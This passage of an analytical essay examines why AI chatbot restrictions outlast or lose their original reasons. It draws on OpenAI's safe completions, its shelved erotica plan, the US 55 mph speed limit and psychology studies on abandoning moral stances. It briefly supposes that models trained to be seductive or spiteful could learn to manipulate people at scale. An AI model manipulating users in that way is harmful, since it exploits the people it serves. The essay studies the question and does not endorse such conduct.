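OpenAI next redesigned refusals, introducing "safe completions" with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier training had taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer in full or decline. That works badly when the same question could come from a student or an arsonist, because the model can't tell who is asking. The new training bases the reward on the answer itself. Breaking the safety policy lowers the reward, and serious breaches lower it more. Among answers that break no policy, more helpful ones get a higher reward, and a refusal that suggests a safe alternative can count as helpful.

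Parts of the safe-completion approach were already in the February Spec. If a user asked how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the assistant was supposed to decline but explain how to appeal the insurer's decision. OpenAI marked a bare refusal as a violation. For information with both harmful and legitimate uses, the Spec recommended giving neutral facts without step-by-step instructions. In September 2025, OpenAI made safe completion the general style for refusals in the Spec. In the release note, OpenAI said it expected responses near safety boundaries to be more helpful and transparent, but gave no figures.

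The original reason, preventing serious harm, had not weakened. OpenAI had found a way to serve the same purpose while reducing C, the burden of running the safeguard. This kind of change is good for a safeguard with a recorded purpose, because the engineers know what the new version has to achieve.

Redesigning a safeguard puts its purpose at greater risk if nobody recorded that purpose. If the researcher's company applied the method to the vindictive negotiator, the chatbot could play the part as long as it produced no usable threats. That would satisfy an engineer who thought the refusal was there to protect customers. The company would probably believe it had kept the safeguard, even though the change would do nothing about the researcher's fear that playing the part shapes the model.

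### The position in 2026

OpenAI has continued to reduce the caution that users find annoying. In March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT, to cut "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, and said the update directly reflected user feedback. That month it also wrote that it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary for the broad range of people who will use the technology.

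It has also added restrictions, mostly for particular users or named harms. In October 2025 it extended its self-harm guidance to cover signs of delusions and mania, and added a root-level section that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, which the company said were grounded in developmental science. They include refusing sexualised or violent immersive role-play with teenagers. The red-line principles cite human safety and human rights, and commit OpenAI to keeping its models from facilitating torture, persecution and weapons of mass destruction.

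The August 2026 update contains a small example of a rule that stayed in place after the reason for it had gone. OpenAI removed guidance written for models that came before its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. In March it had described one such rule, which told earlier models to show their work on hard calculations before giving an answer. Newer models learn to do this in training. If the update removed that rule, recording its reason was useful, because anyone could see that the rule was no longer needed.

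### Cost and poor targeting as a rival explanation

All these changes might have happened whatever the reason for the refusals. Refusing to answer a harmless question loses a developer goodwill and prevents no harm, so any sensible company would stop once it could. On this account, product reasons were no weaker than other reasons in 2025. Developers dropped refusals that lost them goodwill or blocked the wrong requests, and they would have dropped a refusal adopted for even the best moral reason if it had blocked as many harmless requests.

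Much of the evidence fits the view that refusals fell because safeguards became better targeted. Anthropic credited its reduction to finer distinctions between requests. OpenAI's rule against facilitating illegal activity was very broad, but OpenAI kept its privacy rule, with examples that distinguish a mayor's office phone number from her personal one. Safe completions kept the safety purpose of refusals while making responses more helpful.

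The copyright rules also suggest that a product reason can keep an unpopular refusal in place as long as the reason stays strong. OpenAI's models still had to refuse requests for copyrighted song lyrics or paywalled articles. Many users probably want these, and the harm of supplying one song is far from catastrophic, but the legal risk to OpenAI remained high.

The 2024 rule on not-safe-for-work content allows a closer test because it put erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity under one standard of professional propriety. By February 2025, OpenAI had separated them. It barred slurs under a top-level rule against hateful content aimed at protected groups. Avoiding profanity became a default that a user could override just by asking the assistant to talk like a pirate. Erotica and gore stayed restricted outside suitable contexts, but OpenAI was already exploring how to allow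 more of both.

Four restrictions lost the same reason at about the same time, and the one OpenAI could link to a recorded harm ended up strongest. This would be expected if the recorded reason matters. But the restrictions also differed in how much they got in users' way. Few people have a good use for a chatbot that insults ethnic groups, whereas a ban on swearing hinders both novelists and casual users. Four restrictions at one company are too few to tell which difference explains the result.

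Meta's political refusals are harder to attribute to poor targeting. If their purpose was to keep the company out of controversy, refusing to discuss debated topics was a fairly direct way to do that. They became a liability when refusing began to look partisan. Here the change in the product reason seems to explain more of the reduction, although the refusals were also unhelpful to users who wanted an answer.

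The two explanations also overlap in how developers measure over-refusal. Graders can label test prompts as safe or unsafe only according to the harms they know about, so a refusal that serves an unrecorded purpose will look like poor targeting. Suppose graders judge 200 of a model's refusals unnecessary, but 20 of those guard against something that only a departed researcher had worried about. If a new version cuts the 200 refusals evenly by 45 per cent, it will make 90 fewer, including nine of the 20 that served the researcher's purpose. The developer will count all 90 as an improvement.

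## When new reasons replace the one that weakened: erotic content in ChatGPT and the US 55 mph speed limit

OpenAI kept its restriction on erotica after announcing that it would soon end. The company was already exploring a change in early 2025, when it noted in the Model Spec that many people wanted a "grown-up mode". In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised erotica to verified adults by December. By late November 2026 OpenAI still hadn't released it. The company had said that the original danger was under control, but by then other people had different reasons to keep the restriction. Similarly, the United States adopted a 55 mph speed limit in 1974 to save fuel and kept it for two decades, largely because it also saved lives.

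### The 2021 ban and the plan to lift it

Steven Adler led OpenAI's product safety team in the spring of 2021. In a New York Times essay, republished by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he recalls that stories in one customer's text-based role-playing game, which ran on OpenAI's technology, often turned into sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abductions. One analysis classed more than 30 per cent of players' conversations as explicitly lewd. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models.

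Adler says his team worried about how intensely users became attached to chatbots and about what volatile sexual exchanges might do to people with poor mental health, not about erotica itself. The team had no tools to manage those risks, so it decided that erotica would have to wait. By that reasoning, the ban could be lifted once the tools improved.

But the rule in the 2024 Model Spec referred only to the standard of professional propriety, not to emotional attachment. Adler's essay, written more than four years after the event, is still the clearest public account of why the ban began.

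OpenAI made ChatGPT more cautious again in 2025, after reports of users in mental distress and a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide. In a podcast that August, Altman said he was proud that the company had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar", which might have increased growth at the expense of its long-term goals (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). He added that the company was sometimes tempted.

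Two months later he announced the change in a post on 14 October, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health. He wrote that it had now mitigated the serious problems and had new tools, so it could safely relax most of the restrictions. In December, OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults, under a principle of treating adult users like adults.

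Altman therefore cited progress on mental health to justify relaxing restrictions in general, and adult freedom to justify allowing erotica in particular. But if Adler is right about 2021, the ban on erotica had also depended on the mental-health risk, and Altman could hardly have lifted it without claiming that the risk had fallen. Adler doubted that claim. OpenAI had published figures on how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts or psychosis, but no earlier figures for comparison. Here, "the reason weakened" means that OpenAI said it had.

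The reaction surprised Altman. He told critics that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world", and Fortune (2025) reported that he complained people had focused on erotica when it was only one example of greater freedom for adults. The investor Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could restrict the feature to adults well enough, so he predicted that parents would keep their children off ChatGPT.

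The launch then slipped several times. In December 2025, according to Storyboard18, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, moved it to the first quarter of 2026 and said the company would improve its age prediction first. That month Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo and told teams to focus on the core ChatGPT experience, according to Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*, which cites other press reports. In February 2026, Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* reported traces of a "Naughty chats" option in development, so work on the feature had evidently continued.

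In early March OpenAI postponed the launch without setting a new date. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the newspaper that it was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026). In September Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) found that there was still no launch date and ChatGPT could still refuse explicit requests. OpenAI doesn't seem to have revived the plan in October or November.

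OpenAI did deliver other parts of Altman's October post. He had promised more control over ChatGPT's tone within weeks, and in November 2025 OpenAI offered a wider choice of personalities with its GPT-5.1 models. The March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, which cut refusals and caveats, came out the same month OpenAI shelved erotica. The company was still relaxing restrictions in general, so its reversal on erotica needs a separate explanation.

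### Why OpenAI changed its mind

OpenAI gave some reasons publicly. Most of the others come from two newspaper investigations that relied on unnamed sources. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) recounts the Financial Times investigation at length, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises an earlier one by the Wall Street Journal.

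| Explanation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Other features mattered more to more users | OpenAI spokesperson, March 2026 |
| Age prediction had to improve first | Fidji Simo, December 2025 |
| Too little was known about the effects of erotic chats | OpenAI, to the Financial Times |
| The company's wellbeing advisers all opposed the plan | Wall Street Journal, unnamed sources |
| Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios | Financial Times, unnamed sources |
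| Investors thought the risk to OpenAI's reputation too high for a small gain | Financial Times, unnamed sources |
| Employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission | Financial Times, mostly unnamed sources |

OpenAI's explanation about priorities is at least partly true. The week it shelved erotica, OpenAI also announced the end of Sora, its video app. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that the company called both "side quests" and wanted to return to productivity tools such as coding assistants. Sora had nothing to do with erotic chats, so the company was dropping consumer projects for reasons that went beyond erotica. But priorities explain a delay better than an indefinite hold. When OpenAI postponed the launch in early March, it said that it still believed in treating adults like adults and needed more time to get the experience right, according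 to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

Age prediction was a more specific obstacle. OpenAI explained the method in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) when it began the rollout in January. A model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the account's age, when it is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. If an account appears to belong to a minor, ChatGPT restricts sexual, romantic and violent role-play, among other things. Adults misclassified as minors can restore full access by submitting a selfie to an identity-checking company.

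According to the Wall Street Journal, the system at one point mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults. With some 100 million under-age users a week, that would be about 12 million if the errors fell evenly. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* notes that OpenAI told the newspaper its system met industry standards and that none would be foolproof. The company could mistake fewer minors for adults by treating more doubtful accounts as under-age, but it would then mistake more adults for minors, and some adults were already complaining of that in March.

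OpenAI could have avoided part of the problem by requiring proof of age from everyone who wanted erotica. Altman had promised the feature to "verified" adults, and OpenAI already offered a selfie check to correct wrong age predictions. But The Next Web says the plan relied on age prediction instead of firm identity checks. A compulsory check would have deterred some adults, and determined teenagers might still have got past it. Even so, the inaccuracy of age prediction seems to have made the safe version of the product less attractive rather than impossible.

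The advisers raised a different objection. OpenAI had set up its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) to advise on healthy interactions with AI, and presented it on the day of Altman's October post, reportedly hours before it. When the company briefed the council in January 2026, all eight members reportedly opposed the plan. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get round the age limit. One adviser pointed to people who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT. But OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead regardless, and it kept preparing the launch for about two more months, so the warning can't have been enough on its own to stop the plan.

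Investors may have had more influence. Some reportedly asked why OpenAI would endanger its reputation for a product with a relatively small upside. A scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had just shown the risk. Users prompted Grok to undress people in photographs, including people who appeared to be minors, and many of the images spread on X. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, writes that xAI faced threats of legal action and bans in some regions and had to change the product.

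OpenAI's planned feature would have produced only text at launch, so unlike Grok's image tool, it couldn't have undressed real people in photographs. Investors worried about headlines may not have cared much about the difference, especially since OpenAI was already facing several lawsuits over users' deaths. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this on the record.

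The feature was also harder to build than OpenAI's engineers expected, because the company had trained its models to avoid sexual content and now had to get them to produce it reliably. Models trained on data with sexual material also wrote about incest and bestiality, and this was difficult to filter out. These difficulties protected the restriction but didn't give anyone a reason to want it, so they are part of the burden of removal in the keep-or-remove rule.

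Some employees also objected, questioning whether the product fitted OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting humanity, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report. One senior employee left over the plan and told the Financial Times that AI shouldn't replace friends or family. OpenAI also dismissed a vice-president who had spoken against the plan. The company says her opposition was not the reason, and she denies the allegation it gave instead.

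### What kept the restriction in place

Most plausibly, several of these pressures combined. OpenAI had little attention to spare, and the feature was hard to build, likely to reach children and unpopular with investors. The company could avoid these problems by keeping the existing restriction. Apart from the doubts about the mission, these are product reasons. Some of them barely existed when OpenAI adopted the ban in 2021, and the Grok scandal had not yet happened.

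The old reason also came back. The advisers' fear of emotional dependence is close to what Adler says worried his team, and OpenAI told the Financial Times that it wanted long-term research on erotic chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product. In October Altman had presented the mental-health risk as largely dealt with, but by March the company was citing a lack of "empirical evidence" about a closely related risk. The new reasons gave OpenAI grounds to delay, and during the delay people reopened the question that Altman had treated as closed.

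None of this shows that the restriction lasted because of anyone's deeper purpose. Suppose an employee had supported the 2021 ban because she feared that models trained to be seductive would learn to manipulate people on a large scale. She would have got the outcome she wanted in 2026, but investors who feared for the brand and managers who wanted better coding tools would have produced it without ever hearing of her concern. The employees who appealed to the mission came nearest to a reason beyond the product, but outsiders can't tell how much their objection counted.

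She would also have been lucky in her choice of subject. Sexual content gets attention from journalists, regulators, parents and investors, so when one reason to restrict it weakens, another is often available. The refusal to play a vindictive negotiator, in the invented example of the bargaining company, doesn't get that attention. If the product team stopped worrying about embarrassing screenshots, a scandal at a rival firm probably wouldn't supply a new reason for the refusal.

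The reasons that kept the restriction in place could weaken too. Age prediction may improve, attention to the Grok affair will fade, and the company may again have engineers available. OpenAI has never withdrawn its principle of treating adults like adults. The need for research on attachment may last longest, since the company would have to wait for findings before it acts, but OpenAI has not announced what result would settle the matter or when to expect one.

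For now, the legal pressure is growing. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. OpenAI's newest measures on sexual content, announced on 16 November in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, add protections for children.

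### A restriction split by age

In the meantime OpenAI had used age prediction to tighten the rules for teenagers. In September 2025 it had said it would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom where these conflicted (OpenAI, *Building towards age prediction*, 2025). On 18 August 2026 it launched a separate version of the chatbot for teenagers (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Users get this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system judges them to be under 18.

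The new rules ban sexual role-play. OpenAI also wants the chatbot to avoid romantic talk with teenagers, avoid making them emotionally reliant on it, and never hint that it is conscious or has feelings. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, Constantin (2026) quotes Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, as saying that the model shouldn't call itself a friend. *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (Axios, 2026) reports that the rules also bar terms of endearment and that teenagers will get more frequent reminders to take a break.

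Altman had promised adults nearly the reverse, writing in his October post that ChatGPT should act like a friend if users wanted it to. The rules therefore allow this behaviour with an 18-year-old but not with a 17-year-old. OpenAI bases the difference on developmental science, and there is a fair case for it, since teenagers differ from adults in impulse control and in how they perceive risk. The technology writer Mike Elgan was more critical, arguing in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) that the launch was an admission that the company knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to do so for adults.

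A split like this should help a restriction on children last, because protecting them no longer requires restricting adults. It also removes child safety as an argument for restricting adults, at least to the extent that the age check works. Until 2026, someone who wanted chatbots not to simulate affection for any user could cite the millions of teenagers using ChatGPT. Now OpenAI can answer that teenagers have their own version.

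This matters most to people who worry about the model rather than the user. If training a model to express love also makes it better at manipulation, a rule for teenagers' accounts doesn't address that, because the model can still have the ability when it talks to adults.

The teen version may also protect teenagers less than its rules suggest. In October the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested it and called it an unacceptable risk, saying it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). By August OpenAI trusted its age prediction enough to sort all its users, but it didn't bring back the adult mode. Putting an adult in the teen version by mistake is less serious than letting a child into an erotic chat, which would cause a scandal, because the adult only gets a duller chatbot and can take a selfie to fix the error. Still,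 OpenAI's choice suggests that the system's accuracy was never the only obstacle.

### A speed limit adopted to save fuel

The history of the 55 mph limit is much longer and is now complete. In October 1973, Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States. Congress responded with the Emergency Highway Energy Conservation Act, which President Nixon signed on 2 January 1974. Until then, states had set their own limits, often 70 or 75 mph on the best rural roads. The Act required them to adopt 55 mph or lose federal approval for highway projects. Its stated purpose was to save fuel, and it was due to expire in mid-1975, or sooner if the President declared the shortage over.

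Road deaths fell from about 54,000 in 1973 to about 45,000 in 1974. The embargo ended in March 1974, but Congress made the limit permanent in a law that President Ford signed in January 1975. By then the limit was meant to save lives as well as fuel, and the fall in deaths was a large part of the argument for keeping it.

The speed limit caused only part of the fall. Petrol was also scarce and expensive, and people drove less. Congress later asked the National Research Council to separate these effects. In its report *55: A Decade of Experience* (1984), the Council estimated that slower and more even speeds had prevented 3,000 to 5,000 deaths in 1974, and were still preventing 2,000 to 4,000 a year in the early 1980s. The limit saved only about 2 per cent of the fuel that highway traffic used. By then safety was a much stronger reason for the limit than saving fuel.

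Safety also had organisations to defend it. The National Safety Council and the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety worked on road deaths whatever the price of oil, and from 1975 the federal government kept a detailed record of every fatal crash. People who wanted a higher limit had to explain why some additional deaths were acceptable. The limit shows what can happen when a measure turns out to serve a second purpose and people who care about that purpose notice. It isn't an example of a borrowed rationale, since few of its first supporters seem to have been safety campaigners using the oil crisis as a pretext.

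Safety alone sustained the limit for less time than it might seem. A second oil crisis in 1979 revived the fuel argument, and oil prices stayed fairly high until they collapsed in 1986. In April 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates, and most soon did. On those roads, where drivers resented the limit most, it lasted little more than a year after oil became cheap, though it lasted until late 1995 elsewhere.

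Every driver could feel the delay the limit caused. The National Research Council estimated that it added roughly a billion hours of travel a year. At 3,000 deaths prevented, the middle of the council's range, that comes to about 38 years of travel for each life saved. Many people would accept that trade if it were explained to them this way, but a driver on an empty road in Nevada experiences only the delay. Most drivers on such roads ignored the limit. Montana continued to treat it as a conservation measure, its original purpose, and fined violators five dollars for wasting fuel.

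Researchers also disputed the safety case. In *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?* (1994), Lave and Elias looked at whole states instead of single roads and found that death rates fell by 3.4 to 5.1 per cent in states that had raised the limit on rural interstates. They argued that faster interstates drew drivers away from more dangerous roads, and that police who no longer had to enforce 55 on them could do more useful work. If they were right, the second reason for the limit had also weakened, at least for rural interstates.

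Congress didn't settle that dispute when it repealed the national limit in November 1995. The new Republican majority wanted to return powers to the states, and it presented repeal mainly as a question of who should set speed limits. President Clinton said the repeal troubled him, but he signed the bill, which also funded highways. *Long-Term Effects of Repealing the National Maximum Speed Limit in the United States* (Friedman, Hedeker and Richter, 2009) estimates that higher limits caused about 12,500 deaths between 1995 and 2005, an increase of 3.2 per cent across all roads and 9.1 per cent on rural interstates. Defenders of the repeal pointed out that deaths per mile driven kept falling after 1995. Both can be true, because cars were getting safer and more people were wearing seat belts.

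### Defenders, evidence and time

The two restrictions differ most in who defended them for the new reason. The groups that defended the speed limit worked on road deaths permanently, and they would have opposed a higher limit in any year. OpenAI's investors objected to a particular product at a bad moment. They have no lasting interest in keeping erotica out of ChatGPT, and if a competitor made a lot of money from it without a scandal, they might ask why OpenAI was holding back. The advisory council is closer to a permanent defender, but it can only advise, and OpenAI was ready to overrule it.

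The public also knows much less about what the ban on erotica prevents than it knew about the effect of the speed limit. By 1984 the speed limit had ten years of death counts and an official estimate of its effect, which opponents had to answer. Press reports have given error rates for age prediction, but these measure how well the system sorts users, not whether erotic chats harm anyone. Adler proposed that AI companies publish regular reports on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter, so that outsiders could follow the trend. Such figures could also show that the risk is small, which would give OpenAI a better argument for lifting the ban than it had in October 2025.

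The national speed limit lasted almost 22 years after the embargo ended. By November 2026, the restriction on erotica had lasted about 13 months after Altman said it would end. Part of the difference may be that repeal needed a majority in Congress and a president's signature, while OpenAI can change its rules whenever its managers agree. OpenAI had to build a new product to lift this ban, which gave objectors several months to be heard, but most refusals would be much quicker to remove.

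Good evidence and committed defenders slowed the repeal of the speed limit and made its effect on safety fairly clear, but they didn't prevent it, as many voters and legislators preferred faster roads or state control. Congress relaxed the limit first on rural interstates, where the safety argument was weaker because the roads were well built and had low death rates for the distance driven. Friedman and colleagues later found that deaths rose by the largest percentage on those same roads. OpenAI's restrictions vary by age, and so far only teenagers are covered by a rule against the chatbot saying it loves them.

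## Whether moral reasons hold better than practical ones

The 55 mph limit probably lasted longer as a way of saving lives than it would have as a way of saving petrol. This may be partly because saving lives is a moral reason, and many people think nobody should give up a moral reason just because it has become inconvenient. If so, the researcher at the bargaining company has another argument for recording her fear of spiteful AI, since preventing suffering is a moral reason and protecting the brand is a practical one.

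A moral reason could protect a safeguard in two ways. Outsiders might think worse of a company that abandons a moral position than of one that reverses a business decision, which would add to R, the burden of removal in the keep-or-remove rule. People who hold a moral reason might also be slower to give it up, so w, the weight they give to the advocates' purpose, would stay high for longer. Psychologists have studied both possibilities, though mostly in politicians who change their minds and people who stop eating meat.

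### The penalty for dropping a moral stance

*Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) reports 15 studies with 5,552 participants in total. In one, described in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018), nearly 800 people recruited online read a statement by a member of the US Congress about the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Some politicians gave a moral justification ("it's a matter of justice") and others a practical one, such as the cost of changing government systems. Participants rated the politician, learned that he or she had switched sides, read an explanation and then rated the politician again. Other studies used business leaders, including a manager deciding whether to adopt an environmentally friendly supply system.

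The philosopher Fritz reports in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* that participants tended to judge leaders more harshly if the stance they had dropped was moral.

| Rating of leaders whose first stance was moral | Studies that measured it | Results in the predicted direction | Statistically significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hypocritical | 15 | 15 | 11 |
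| Less effective | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| Less worthy of support | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Fradera calls the effect modest. Such an effect can be expected to produce some non-significant results in studies averaging about 370 participants, so the finding on hypocrisy looks fairly solid. The evidence that leaders lose support is weaker, and a company would care more about losing support than about being called a hypocrite.

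Even participants who fully agreed with the leader's new view called the leader hypocritical. According to Kreps and colleagues, people treat a moral stance as a commitment that its holder shouldn't break. Where the studies included leaders who abandoned a moral position for practical reasons, participants judged them even more harshly. That case is the closest match to a company that adopts a safeguard to prevent suffering and drops it because it costs too much.

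The team found little that softened these judgments. Two excuses helped somewhat. Participants thought a leader more courageous, but no less hypocritical, when the leader cited a transforming experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, or blamed outside circumstances instead of admitting to a change of opinion. Participants also still saw hypocrisy when a leader tied the new position to the same moral value as the old one.

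Fritz doubts that the penalty is as hard to avoid as this suggests. A sincere change of mind isn't hypocritical, and in ordinary life people use tone of voice, facial expression and long acquaintance to tell whether someone is sincere, but the participants had only a few sentences of text. This is a good objection for a senator whom voters have watched for years. It matters less for companies, which usually announce policy changes in a few paragraphs on a website, much like the statements in the studies.

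Ratings of imaginary leaders also don't show what people do. Tavits (2007), in *Principle vs. Pragmatism*, examined actual elections, using party policies in 23 democracies over 40 years. Voters tended to reward parties that shifted on practical issues, mainly economic ones, and to desert parties that shifted on matters of principle. *Hobgoblins of Voter Minds*, a blog post about the research, points out that parties that shifted on principle lost votes even when they moved in the same direction as the voters. It lists environmental protection among the matters of principle.

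This evidence is useful here because a party is an organisation that outlives its leaders. But Tavits sorted policies by subject, not by the reason a party gave for them. A clean-air law would count as a matter of principle even if the party defended it as a way to cut hospital bills. So her results may mean that changing course on some subjects is risky, whatever the recorded reason. If the same is true of AI, a safeguard against extreme suffering might be awkward to drop even if its recorded reason were "brand protection", provided that people understood what the safeguard did.

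### Surprise as part of the explanation

Moral reasons may get some of their force from surprise rather than from morality. Jacob Teeny, Jaroth Lanzalotta and Richard Petty found that surprise helps to explain why breaking a moral stance looks so bad. People don't expect anyone to violate a moral position, so they judge a violation more severely, according to Kellogg Insight's summary of the work, *The Surprising Role of … Surprise … in Hypocrisy* (2023). Teeny's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology compares this to getting a C on an exam, which hurts more when the student expected an A.

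Vaughan-Johnston (2023) suggests in *Hypocrisy judgements are affected by target attitude strength* that observers may treat moral attitudes as special because they assume people are strongly committed to them and have built other beliefs around them. Acting against any attitude held this way would be surprising and might also make the person look inauthentic.

If these accounts are right, a company that loudly and repeatedly promised something for a practical reason could face nearly as much backlash for dropping it as one that made a moral promise. A company could also reduce the backlash for dropping a moral commitment by making the change less surprising, for example by expressing doubts a year ahead and then narrowing the commitment in small revisions. People who already expect technology companies to put money first won't be very surprised whatever the company does.

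### Broken absolutes and honest flexibility

Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023) found in *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* that stating moral commitments with exceptions can backfire, although the studies of leaders who changed their minds might suggest that a cautious company should do so to avoid ever breaking one. In six studies with 3,545 participants, they compared people who declared that it is never okay to lie with people who said that it is sometimes okay. Both groups then told equivalent lies. Only the first group were hypocrites, yet participants often judged them less harshly.

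The difference in moral ratings ranged from 0.34 to 0.71 standard deviations across the five experiments, which psychologists would usually call small to fairly large. Few participants believed that lying is never acceptable, but they still trusted a speaker who said so more than one who allowed exceptions. They took the strict statement as a sign of future honesty, even after catching the speaker in a lie. US government officials who took part in the research also expected people to judge flexibility more harshly than hypocrisy.

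This is compatible with the work of Kreps and colleagues, because the two teams compared different things. Kreps's team studied leaders who had all changed position and tested whether it mattered that the old position had been moral, while Huppert's team studied speakers who had all lied and tested whether the strictness of their principle mattered. Unlike Kreps's leaders, Huppert's hypocrites kept saying that lying is wrong, so listeners could still hope for better behaviour.

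Suppose the bargaining company could publicly promise either never to train its models to beat one another, or to avoid this unless rival models pull ahead. The conditional promise is more honest, since the company would probably give way to competition. But if people react to companies as Huppert's participants reacted to individuals, the company might lose more trust by making the conditional promise and keeping it than by making the absolute one and breaking it. The penalty for abandoning a moral reason might also lead companies to leave broken promises on their websites instead of announcing that the promises no longer apply.

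An AI developer might be judged less harshly for saying nothing than for making either promise. Huppert and colleagues found that people judged flexible speakers more negatively than speakers who took no stance on honesty, and earlier research they cite found a similar result for hypocrites. But their own experiments all concern honesty, and people may accept exceptions to a rule about training methods more readily than exceptions to a rule about lying.

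### How long people keep an ethical diet

Vegetarians offer something close to a natural test of whether people stick to moral reasons, since some give up meat for the sake of animals and others for their health. Some also give a reason in public that isn't their own. Rosenfeld and Tomiyama (2022), in *How proximal are pescatarians to vegetarians*, cite research showing that meat-eaters view ethical vegetarians more negatively than people who avoid meat for their health, and they find it unsurprising that many vegetarians emphasise health in public. An ethical vegetarian who does this still knows her moral reason, unlike a company that has heard only the product reason for a safeguard.

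In *Differences between health and ethical vegetarians*, Hoffman, Stallings and colleagues (2013) report an anonymous online survey of American vegetarians. In it, 234 respondents said they first became vegetarian for ethical reasons, which included religion and the environment, and 58 said they did so for health or weight loss.

| | Ethical | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Average years as a vegetarian, grouped by original reason | 10.0 | 5.9 |
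| Average years as a vegetarian, grouped by current reason | 9.7 | 7.4 |
| Share who still gave the same kind of reason | 92.3% | 63.8% |

The four-year gap between people with different original reasons was statistically significant, but the smaller gap between people with different current reasons was not. Even the larger gap was small compared with the variation within each group. Some people had been vegetarian for decades and others for months, and their original reason accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in how long they had been vegetarian. Time magazine reported a similar pattern from a survey of 246 vegans, in which those motivated by ethics had kept to the diet for about eight years on average and those motivated by health for about five and a half.

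These figures don't show that people with health reasons give up sooner, because Hoffman and colleagues surveyed only people who were still vegetarian. The averages could differ just because the two groups started at different times. Suppose a tenth of vegetarians give up each year whatever their reason, but ethical vegetarians have been starting at a steady pace for 30 years and health vegetarians for only ten. The ethical vegetarians who remain will have kept the diet for about 8.4 years on average, and the health vegetarians for about 4.2.

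Recruitment adds to the problem. Most participants came through a Facebook advertisement headed "Make a Difference", and none were paid. Hoffman and colleagues think this may have attracted ethical vegetarians and people with unusually strong convictions. Participants also chose their own reasons for giving up meat. A person who does it for the sake of animals may be more stubborn, or have more vegetarian friends, than someone who does it to lose weight, and might have kept to a health diet just as long. The same selection problem arises with AI developers that accept open reasons.

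A better study would follow people from the start and count those who quit. The closest one Hoffman and colleagues mention is a 2010 report by Charles Stahler, which found that ethical vegetarians were no more likely than health vegetarians to keep the diet over three years. That is one short period, and Hoffman and colleagues don't give the sample size, but the share of people who keep the diet is much closer to a removal rate than the number of years they have been on it so far.

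*To eat or not to eat* (2012) compared 196 people who were limiting animal products with 51 who had stopped. The current limiters were more likely to have changed their diet gradually and to have joined a vegetarian or vegan group, and they described their way of eating as part of who they were. Joining a group may result from commitment as much as cause it. Still, political scientists report a similar pattern in laws, which tend to last when people organise around them.

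People's moral views are also less steady than they might seem. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants judged the same moral dilemmas several times, and some changed their answers. Few of the changes seemed to come from further thought or discussion, and people who had changed once were more likely to change again. Someone who has arranged her diet or career around a moral view may well hold it more firmly than the participants held theirs, since answering an imaginary dilemma commits nobody to anything. But a manager who merely agreed in a meeting that preventing suffering matters is perhaps more like the participants.

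The most encouraging figure for advocates who borrow reasons is the low share of health vegetarians who kept their original reason. Of the 58 who began for their health, 16 now gave an ethical reason as their main one, whereas only 12 of the 234 ethical vegetarians had moved to health. Fox and Ward (2008), in *Health, ethics and environment*, likewise suggest that vegetarians may add reasons to their first one over time. Hoffman and colleagues think health vegetarians may pick up the ethical case from magazines, cookbooks and other vegetarians. A product team that adopted the scoring rule for the sake of the brand might similarly come to care about spite, but only if somebody at the company talks about it.

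### From individuals to companies

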